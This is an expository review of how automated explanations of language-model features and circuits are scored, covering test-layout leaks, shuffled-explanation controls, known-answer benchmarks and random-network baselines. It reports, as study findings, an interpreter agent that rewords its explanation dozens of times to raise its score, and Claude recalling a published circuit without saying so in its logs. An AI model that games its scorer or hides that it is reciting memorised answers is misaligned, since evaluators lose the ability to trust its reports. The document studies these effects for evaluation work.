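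Modern scoring methods are also sensitive to the choice of text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Drawing different activating examples from the same corpus was enough to change which features scored well. Stable differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation in simulation scores, and for 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. The average scores did not show this instability. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora.

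Some difference between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for program code may rarely activate on Wikipedia text. But the lists of top features also did not match between two general collections of web text. Each corpus in these experiments had only 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used ten million, so larger evaluations may give more consistent results.

### How the scores and test sets work

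Simulation scoring pools all the tokens from all the test passages and calculates one correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is a token's real activation, p is the scorer's prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Each sum runs over every token in the set. Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers usually grade by balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating items accepted + share of other items rejected)

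The two kinds of item count equally, although activating passages are far rarer than that in real text.

Most units are inactive nearly all the time, so a small random sample of text would contain few or no strong activations. OpenAI therefore used top-and-random sets, which combine passages that activate the unit strongly with random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and kept the 20 on which the feature activated most. The explainer read five of these. The scorer then predicted activations for another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

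The explainer and the scorer saw different fragments, so the test data were held out in the usual sense. But both sets of strong fragments came from the top of the same ranking, as in the Quora example. When the researchers scored the same explanations on random fragments alone, the scores were significantly lower. They expected this, partly because correlations from small samples of rare events tend to be too low, so we can't attribute the whole drop to bias.

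Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on passages from all ten deciles of activation strength. Explanations based on the strongest activations were good at rejecting inactive passages but missed many of the weaker activations, a problem that testing only on the top passages would have hidden. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that evaluations by crowd workers still typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable.

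Drawing from the whole range of activation strengths is becoming more common. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026) uses 20 activating and 20 non-activating windows for each feature, and aims to take the activating ones evenly from four bands of activation strength. This improves the selection of windows, but the way the software crops and marks them can still reveal the answers.

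### A rule that looks only at the middle token

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well a scorer can do on such tests while ignoring the explanation. Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For features in the language model GPT-2 small, a test usually has 20 activating windows and 5 non-activating ones, each 17 tokens long.

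The software centers each activating window on the token with the highest activation, so that token is usually ninth. It was ninth in 91.3% of the activating windows for 500 features that Chen picked at random. The software then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the window, so it nearly always marks the ninth. In non-activating windows, it marks positions chosen by a random number generator. It restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so it keeps marking the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

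Chen's rule is to answer "yes" if the ninth token is marked. On 1,001 stored tests, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code and infer which version had produced the tests. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall in the non-activating windows, so Chen repeated the calculation with those marks placed at random. The rule's score fell to 0.880. This is about what we would expect, because the non-activating windows have an average of 3.6 marks across 17 positions, so the rule would find a mark in the middle and wrongly accept the window about 21% of the time. With the marks placed at random, the rule beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is not clearly better than half.

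The number of marks in a window can reveal the answer, regardless of their positions. The software gives every non-activating window in a test the same number of marks, based on how many tokens are active at all in the activating windows. But in the activating windows it marks only the stronger of those tokens, an average of 1.9 per window. A rule that answers "yes" whenever a window's number of marks differs from the non-activating number scored 0.969.

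The hints differ between software packages. Neuronpedia's newer tests, on the model Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere. The middle-token rule scored only 0.552 on these tests, but counting marks scored 0.981. Delphi, the open-source software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, no longer centres its windows by default. But its current version always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating window, and rarely marks that token in an activating one.

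| Test items | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 fuzzing tests | Middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same, random marks in non-activating windows | Middle token has a mark | 0.880 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 fuzzing tests | Number of marks differs from the fixed number | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 27 fuzzing tests | Number of marks differs from the fixed number | 0.981 | 0.794 |
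| Items that Chen built with Delphi | 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | No stored results |

Chen also found that Delphi tests explanations partly on the same examples used to write them. Its code draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 activating test examples for every feature.

### The most that marks can reveal

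Chen also gives a limit on how well any rule of this kind can do. Take some property of the marks, such as their number, and suppose it has these frequencies:

| Number of marks | Activating windows | Non-activating windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% |

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two columns are. To calculate it, add up the differences between them, ignoring signs, and halve the total. Here it is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. It is 0 when the columns are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. A rule that reads only this property can't do better than

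BA = ½ × (1 + TV)

which is 0.7 in the example. Answering "yes" to windows with a single mark achieves it, because this accepts 50% of the activating windows and rejects 90% of the others.

The formula also shows why matching the average isn't enough. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, described an early version of the software in a 2024 blog post that mentioned giving each wrongly marked example the average number of marks across all examples. If half of the correctly marked examples had one mark and half had three, every wrongly marked example would have two. The averages would be equal, but TV would be 1, and counting marks would perfectly separate the correctly marked examples from the wrongly marked ones.

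### Position and order in simulation tests

In simulation tests, the scorer sees unmarked text, but the position of the peak can still reveal the answer. Suppose a set has 25 windows of 17 tokens. In 20 of them, the middle token has an activation of 1, and every other token in the set has an activation of 0. Predicting 1 for every middle token and 0 for all the others would give a correlation of 0.89. On Neuronpedia's real windows, where neighbouring tokens are often active too, the same prediction gave an average correlation of 0.732.

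Pooling the tokens also gives a scorer credit for recognising the active passages, even if it can't tell which words are responsible. This happens because some passages in a top-and-random set are much more active than others. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token. Over 400 neurons, this scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for the predictions GPT-4 made from the explanations.

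Chen thought of this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it didn't see the order of the passages. But GPT-4 could have recognised active passages in other ways, so Chen calculated the score of a predictor that knew only each passage's average activation. That predictor would score 0.288, so a score of 0.160 doesn't by itself show any skill at predicting activations for individual tokens.

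To separate the two skills, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first part is credit for ranking tokens within passages, and the second is credit for ranking the passages themselves. Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted averages. The share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most η.

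Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, on the same 400 neurons. It scored 0.197, clearly better than GPT-4's 0.160, but under this split about three-quarters of the lead came from ranking the passages.

### Windows cut at random places

Cutting the windows differently removes the position hint. Chen ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and found places where each of 49 features was active. For each feature, Chen picked five of these places, cut a 64-token window around each so that the peak could fall anywhere in it, and added five random windows. Predicting activity at the middle token now scored 0.003. Predicting it at the best single position, which Chen identified afterwards from the real activations, scored only 0.015.

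On these windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations, of which 0.285 came from ranking tokens within windows. It scored 0.013 with shuffled explanations, where each feature gets a different feature's explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So a scorer can use an explanation when the layout of the test no longer reveals the answer.

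Two of Chen's attempts to remove the hint failed. Joining four of the old windows into a longer passage only moved the peaks to the middles of the four pieces. Predicting activity at those four places scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476. Chen also discarded an early set of random windows because its peaks clustered near the two ends.

Researchers who recompute activations for such windows also need to include the special token that opens every text. The median correlation between Chen's activations for Neuronpedia's windows and the published values was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it.

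For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the marks from activating windows onto non-activating ones of the same length. If the software uses each activating window's pattern exactly once, both groups have identical marks, and any rule based only on the marks scores 0.5. Chen proved this but didn't build such a test.

### What a shuffled explanation can show

Chen recommends trusting a score only if it beats the score of the best rule that answers the same items without the explanations, and only if shuffling the explanations lowers it to that rule's score or below.

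The older of these checks is shuffling, which gives the scorer an explanation that belongs to a different unit. If the score stays high, the scorer must be getting the answers from something other than the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* paired explanations and neurons at random as a baseline, and EleutherAI gave its scorer random explanations.

A large drop is harder to interpret, because it shows that the explanation helped but not that its details were right. In the earlier example, where computer code activates the unit and recipes don't, an explanation about football fits neither group, so the scorer would probably reject everything and score 0.5. The explanation "Python code that reads or writes files" might score 1.0, but so might "computer code". To check the details, researchers can swap in the explanation of a closely related unit.

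A scorer could also use the explanation and a hint together. Given an unrelated explanation, such as one about football, it might reject every window regardless of the marks. If the explanation is vague but relevant, it might start accepting windows and use the marks to decide the doubtful cases. The shuffled score would then be 0.5 even though the real score was too high, so the explanation-free rule is worth having as well.

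Requiring a score to beat every rule that ignores the explanation can reject scores that carry information. On Neuronpedia's original windows, Jev scored 0.478, well below the roughly 0.72 from predicting the middle token. But Jev was using the explanations, because shuffling them removed about 94% of its score. The comparison with the middle-token rule shows that the items are easy to solve without an explanation, but not that Jev solved them that way. Neither this comparison nor the shuffling test shows whether a unit reflects anything the network learned. Researchers need comparisons with random-weight networks to test that.

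### Whether the hints changed any conclusions

Chen looked for evidence that the language models had used the middle-token hint and found none. The hint pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer. Eleven were activating windows with no mark in the middle, and the three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating windows with a middle mark, and all three scorers rejected every one. A scorer that relied on the hint would have done the opposite, but 16 items are too few to rule out occasional use.

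It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of marks, or some features may just be easier both to explain and to sort by counting.

Chen also tested whether the position hint changes which features look best. Before running the analysis, Chen decided to count the hint as harmful only if Jev's scores on the original windows followed the middle-token prediction more closely than they followed Jev's scores on the random windows. The rank correlation was lower with the middle-token prediction (0.512) than with the scores on random windows (0.732), so the hint may have raised the scores without reordering the features much.

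The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and scores were lower for 44 of the 49 features. The random windows were also longer and contained a different mix of text, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the hint. The ranking test wasn't very sensitive. When Chen tried it on made-up scores, it detected harm only once the position hint accounted for more than half of the mixture, so it could have missed a moderate reshuffling. It also covered only one scorer and one sparse autoencoder.

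The risk is clearer when researchers train a scorer on such windows. Chen trained a small model to predict from explanations which tokens would activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the random windows, the version with explanations dropped to 0.193. Chen's other scorers had no obvious way to discover that the middle token mattered, but a model trained on thousands of labelled windows can learn this easily.

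### An agent, a one-shot method and human experts

An interpreter agent can also adapt to the scoring method if it sees its scores while it works. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe this happening in a LessWrong forum post about their project for SPAR, a research mentoring programme. They first checked Delphi's one-shot explanations of 50 features by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven missed part of the pattern or covered too much, and another seven described the input when the feature concerned what the model would write next. The rest were wrong or hard to read.

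They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences designed to disprove its hypothesis, and turn a feature up or down to see how the model's output changed. It could also request a score for its current explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the automatic explanations. On 27 features, the agent did about as well as the one-shot method and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

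| Average score on 27 features | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Overall | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| One-shot (Delphi) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected that both automatic methods had reached a ceiling on the scores. To test this, they asked human experts to investigate the same features with a full set of tools and write explanations. The experts scored much lower, averaging 67.6% overall against 81.6% and 83.8% for the automatic methods. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary reports 58% against 82% and 84%, but this compares the experts' detection score with the automatic methods' overall averages.

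They call this weak evidence for a ceiling and suggest that many features are too messy for any short explanation. The results fit better with a scorer that can't make good use of a detailed explanation, because if a ceiling alone explained them, careful experts should have ended up close to it, not 14 points below the agent.

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The experts' explanation matches every passage that Delphi's does, and few random passages contain the other two phrases, so a competent scorer should have given it about the same score or a higher one.

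Embedding scores, which use a separate model to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage, give limited support to the same conclusion. The experts were less than two points behind on this measure, but Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed poorly with human ratings of explanations (rank correlation 0.32). Fuzzing and detection agreed better, at 0.69 and 0.59, so they do measure something that people value. Paulo and colleagues also found that human explanations scored about as well as those from language models. The result may differ in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study because the experts wrote their explanations to meet five criteria for accuracy and clarity. Rescoring the same 27 sets of explanations with a stronger model would help to settle this.

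The agent learned what the scorer rewarded. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times without further investigation, for a gain of 2%. It rarely used the tool for changing the model's output, because those results didn't raise its score. Its explanations came to resemble Delphi's over successive versions of its instructions.

A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several strategies and keeping the explanation with the highest score. If Parkhamchuk and Payne reported the same score that was used to pick the explanation, part of that lead was luck. An agent that keeps rewording its explanation could also find a phrase, such as "a single word in the middle of the passage", that helps the scorer use a hint in the test items. Chen's experiments don't show whether this happens, because Chen left the explanations unchanged.

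## Testing the agent where the answer is already known

A score can depend on the explanation and still be too high, because nobody has the full answer to compare the explanation with. Researchers can avoid this by giving the agent a problem whose answer they already know. They can take the answer from a published paper, build a unit whose behaviour they know, or use a network they know contains nothing to find. Someone other than the agent then decides what counts as right.

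### Published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their Claude Opus 4.1 agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent looked competitive with human experts but did no better than a one-shot system. For each circuit, it got 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components. It could look at which earlier tokens an attention head drew on and which next words a component's output favoured. It could also replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and see how the prediction changed. GPT-5 then judged each explanation by matching it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

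This is a multiple-choice test. The circuits had between two and seven published descriptions, so a judge that picked at random would be right half the time on a circuit with two descriptions and one time in seven on a circuit with seven.

The published descriptions may also be wrong, in which case an agent loses marks for a correct answer. One paper described a head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Another paper studied prompts that list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one box, and it labelled a large group of heads as fetching the right object. Across 500 examples, one head in this group attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and another only 2% of the time.

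Mistakes like these tend to lower an agent's grade. If the agent already knows the published answer, its grade goes up.

### What the agent and the judge remembered

The most famous of the six circuits is the indirect-object circuit, which completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe it without running any experiments, and Claude listed the heads by layer and number and gave the role of each. But during the real runs, it did not mention that it recognised the task. Its explanations weren't perfect, and most of them avoided the paper's terminology, so somebody reading the logs could easily have concluded that the agent had worked everything out itself.

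GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit. One of the agent's summaries begins with "Layer 9, Head 9", which the original paper identified as a "name mover" head. If the judge saw those words, it could have chosen the right description from the head's number alone. Removing the numbers before judging would prevent this, but the judge could still accept a vague explanation because it resembles something it recalls from a paper.

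Claude could also guess findings that it hadn't memorised. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the box circuit, it said every time that it didn't recognise the task, but it often described an algorithm much like the published one. Few such behaviours are well documented, so a sensible guess has a good chance of being right. Leaving out memorised circuits is therefore not enough. A useful baseline would be the same model's explanation of each component when given only the task and the component's position, without experimental results. Evaluations could then report how much better the agent does.

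To see whether Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results for the indirect-object task:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × permuted result

The permuted result contains the same numbers in a random order, so a head's attention lands on the wrong tokens. At α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only the permuted ones. Accuracy for both the agent and the one-shot system changed little at first, then fell clearly once α rose above 0.7. A model that was reciting the paper would have kept its score, so Claude's explanations depended on the evidence.

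It is less clear why accuracy held up when α was below 0.7. Claude may have relied on memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. If a head puts 90% of its attention on one name and α is 0.6, that name still gets at least 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in every prompt. The permutation adds a false peak of about 0.54, but if the order changes from prompt to prompt, that peak moves, and after ten prompts a careful reader could still tell what the head does. At α = 0.9, the true peak would be only about 0.09, which is easy to miss.

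The fall in score above 0.7 doesn't rule out memory either. An agent could remember which roles exist in the circuit and use its experiments only to decide which role fits a given head. Noise would then lower its score even though it hadn't discovered any of the roles. To test whether an agent can discover roles, researchers need an unpublished circuit.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't use published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing the weights of one with those of the other should hardly change the network's predictions.

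An attention head has two sets of weights that they swap separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what information it passes on. After each swap, they compare the network's new predictions for the next token with the original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero if the predictions are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

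distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

averaged over 40 prompts. The agent has already sorted the heads into groups with the same function, and the distances make it possible to grade the grouping. Let a be a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the head is much more similar to its own group than to any other, and negative if it is more similar to another group. The table shows the average over all heads for five of the six circuits.

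| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent: mean | Agent: best | One-shot: mean | One-shot: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
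| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, which suggests that the measure has some validity. Both systems beat random grouping on average but usually scored lower than the published groups. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores agreed more closely with the published ones.

This measure avoids the problem of mistaken papers but not of memory, because an agent that recites the published groups for GPT-2 small would get the same score as those groups, 0.21. The score also depends only on how the agent groups the heads, so describing them all wrongly would not lower it.

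Haklay and colleagues suggest that people could use the measure to compare several runs and keep the most coherent grouping. That is a sensible way to choose, but the winner's score tends to overstate how well a typical run does. They produced 15 groupings for each circuit. On acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the published 0.16, while its average was −0.02 with a spread of ±0.17. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, the best of 15 independent attempts would average about 0.28. The 0.30 is therefore the agent's best result in 15 attempts, and we should expect much less from its next one. Part of the winner's score may also come from the particular 40 prompts, and measuring the distances again on new prompts would remove that part.

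### Functions and neurons with known descriptions

An agent can't have memorised the answer to a problem that researchers have just made up. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions built with known descriptions. The agent can't see a function's code, so it chooses inputs, gets the outputs, and writes a description when it is ready.

A thousand of the functions take numbers, for example a sine wave with noise or a straight line that turns random over a short interval. Another thousand change strings, for example by reversing them. The rest take words and most resemble the units in a language model. To build one, Schwettmann and colleagues instructed a small language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is associated with a concept such as road transport and 0 if it isn't. The function's output is

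s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Some functions respond to either of two concepts. Others return facts with a gap in them, such as the capital of any country outside South America.

An agent running on GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. For the functions on words, Schwettmann and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 ten example inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated.

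| What GPT-4 had | Concepts | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ten examples, no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Ten examples, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Guessing scores 0.33 here. Working alone, the agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Once GPT-4 had two relevant examples, further experiments raised its score on relations by 18 points but did not improve its score on concepts. An interpreter agent that starts from the passages with the highest activations also has relevant examples from the start. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may search more widely.

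The grading was quite lenient. An evaluator read the description and three inputs or input-output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions, and picked the one that fitted best. For string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on this test, but the code it wrote for the same functions reproduced the outputs only 23% of the time. In one transcript, a function for the concept of road transport returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus" and only 0.13 for "train", but the agent concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. Asking an evaluator to choose between "motorcycle" and two unrelated words wouldn't expose that mistake. Schwettmann and colleagues found that their test was still more sensitive to small differences than asking a language model to grade the match directly. Taking the wrong options from similar concepts, such as railways, would make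 the test stricter.

A fine-tuned version of Vicuna also did the grading, so if Vicuna associates a word with the wrong concept, the same error could affect both the function and the grade. The functions mostly worked as intended. Words that people had linked to a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words linked to other concepts scored 0.08. But the official answer is the instruction Vicuna received, so an agent could lose marks for accurately describing a quirk in Vicuna's responses.

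Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial vision neurons for MAIA on the same principle. Each neuron is simulated by software that finds objects in pictures, and it activates when its concept is present. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only if a second one is also in the picture. People who compared the descriptions with the true labels preferred MAIA's to MILAN's and found them about as good as the human experts'.

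Constructed units work well for detecting tests that an agent has written from its own explanation. If the true answer is "animals", an agent that answers "dogs" is wrong even if it passed all its own tests.

### Circuits compiled from programs

Khan and colleagues did the same for circuits. Their benchmark uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compiled from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. An earlier project had retrained these networks so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its function. The program therefore provides the right answer for every component. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components. For each component, the agent chooses one of five role tags and writes a short description. It also has to work out each circuit's overall task.

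Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on tags, at 79%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on tasks, at 83%. The descriptions scored lower, reaching at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tags are easier to guess than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 MLPs, the transformer components that process each position in the text separately. The tags "aggregator" and "router" occur 43 times in total, and the other three tags 120 times. This match suggests that attention components are always aggregators or routers, which makes sense because only attention moves information between positions. If so, calling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper" would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without explaining any of them. Qwen-3-Coder, the weakest model, scored 67% on the tags but only 0.25 on its descriptions.

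The task score has a similar problem. The agent sees five input-output examples, and a capable model could often infer from these alone that a network sorts its input. A model that saw the examples but not the circuit would be a good baseline.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions and tasks, and were also among the models that ran the agent. To limit favouritism, Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two judges' scores. This helps a lot, but Claude's answers still needed good scores from two judges made by other companies, while Gemini's needed them from only one. On a sample of 17 components, the combined judges' scores agreed well with people's, at 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

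An agent that explains constructed units well may still do poorly on real ones. The designer of a constructed unit writes the answer first, so a short, accurate description always exists. Many real units respond to several unrelated things, and the best explanation may be a long list or an admission that no pattern is clear. The constructed circuits are also small, averaging about two components, compared with 64 heads in the box circuit. Failure on constructed units is better evidence of how an agent will do on real ones, because an agent that can't explain a simple unit with a clean answer is unlikely to do well on a messy one.

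Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a natural circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. This is encouraging, but other researchers had published an analysis of the circuit in 2025, so the models may have seen it in training.

### The dead salmon

Researchers can also run an analysis where they know there is nothing to find. In a well-known example, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond.

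The error was uncorrected multiple testing. A typical fMRI scan contains about 130,000 voxels. If researchers test each one at p < 0.001, they should expect about 130 false positives from noise alone. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem. The study was meant to persuade the minority of researchers who still skipped the correction to use it.

People often mention the salmon alongside double dipping, but the two errors need different remedies. The salmon analysis used each voxel's data once, to test whether the voxel responded, but it ran many such tests without correcting for their number. It would have become double dipping if the team had then used the same scan to estimate how strongly the chosen voxels responded. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't fix that estimate, just as a strict p-value threshold doesn't fix the score of an agent's winning explanation.

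### Random networks that look interpretable

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) collects similar results for neural networks. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests removes some of these results, as it did for the salmon. In the harder cases, a method's result on a trained network is far better than chance but no better than its result on a random network.

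The paper proposes a test for this. Researchers run their method on the trained network and get a score, T_obs. They then run it on B null networks, for example copies with new random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

One experiment applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on each layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the 100 random copies at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies.

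Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on explanation scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then explained 100 features from each autoencoder, and fuzzing tests scored the explanations. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

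They also included a control in which every occurrence of a token entered the network as a fresh set of random numbers, so no word had the same input twice. Explanations of the control's features scored close to chance. If the scorer had relied on the layout of the marks in the fuzzing tests, the control would probably have scored well too, so hints in the test items are unlikely to explain the high scores on random networks.

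The examples suggest a simpler reason. One feature in an untrained Pythia model fired on the word "papers", and its explanation correctly linked it to that word. The explanation's high score does not show that the network had learned anything about papers.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated how its activation is spread over different tokens:

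H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top passages. H is 0 if the feature fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained networks, H rose from layer to layer, while in random networks it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many different tokens and still got good explanations. Spread is not the same as abstraction, though, as the control's meaningless features had the highest values of all.

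### Partly random autoencoders

A feature depends on both the autoencoder and the subject model, so researchers can also keep the trained model and make the autoencoder partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on three standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a feature that predicts a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

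How surprising this is depends on how random the baselines were. The closest match came from the "soft-frozen" version, in which each feature's direction starts out random and may move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any learned direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoders could therefore learn a great deal.

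Baselines with less freedom did worse on most measures. When Korznikov and colleagues completely froze the decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they froze the encoder, which determines what activates each feature, only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7. The exception was finding concepts, where the frozen decoder scored the same as the trained autoencoder (0.70) at one setting. With more than 70,000 features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

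Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An agent could therefore explain an autoencoder's feature perfectly even if the network has no such feature. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real features, so the percentages may differ in a real model.

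### Running the same analysis on null data

A null network is a fair comparison only if it goes through the same process as the trained one. Neuroscientists call this the Same Analysis Approach, and Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) illustrate it with an experiment in which a person sees conditions A and B once in each of four scanning runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so that the order shouldn't matter. Suppose the brain doesn't distinguish A from B, but the reading is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second.

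| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. Suppose the researchers train a classifier on three runs and test it on the fourth. If they leave out run 1, the training data average 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the classifier learns that A has higher readings. In run 1 the opposite is true, and it gets both answers wrong. The same happens with every other run, so its accuracy is 0%, although we would expect 50%.

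Researchers puzzled by this result might check whether reaction times differ between A and B. A t-test, the usual choice, will show no difference, even if reaction times follow the same pattern as the brain data. If they run the reaction times through the classifier instead, they will get 0% again and discover that trial order is the problem. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the identical analysis on three kinds of data: the variables of the experimental design, such as trial order; other measurements, such as reaction times; and simulated data with no effect. They also recommend a positive control, which checks that the analysis can find an effect when there is one.

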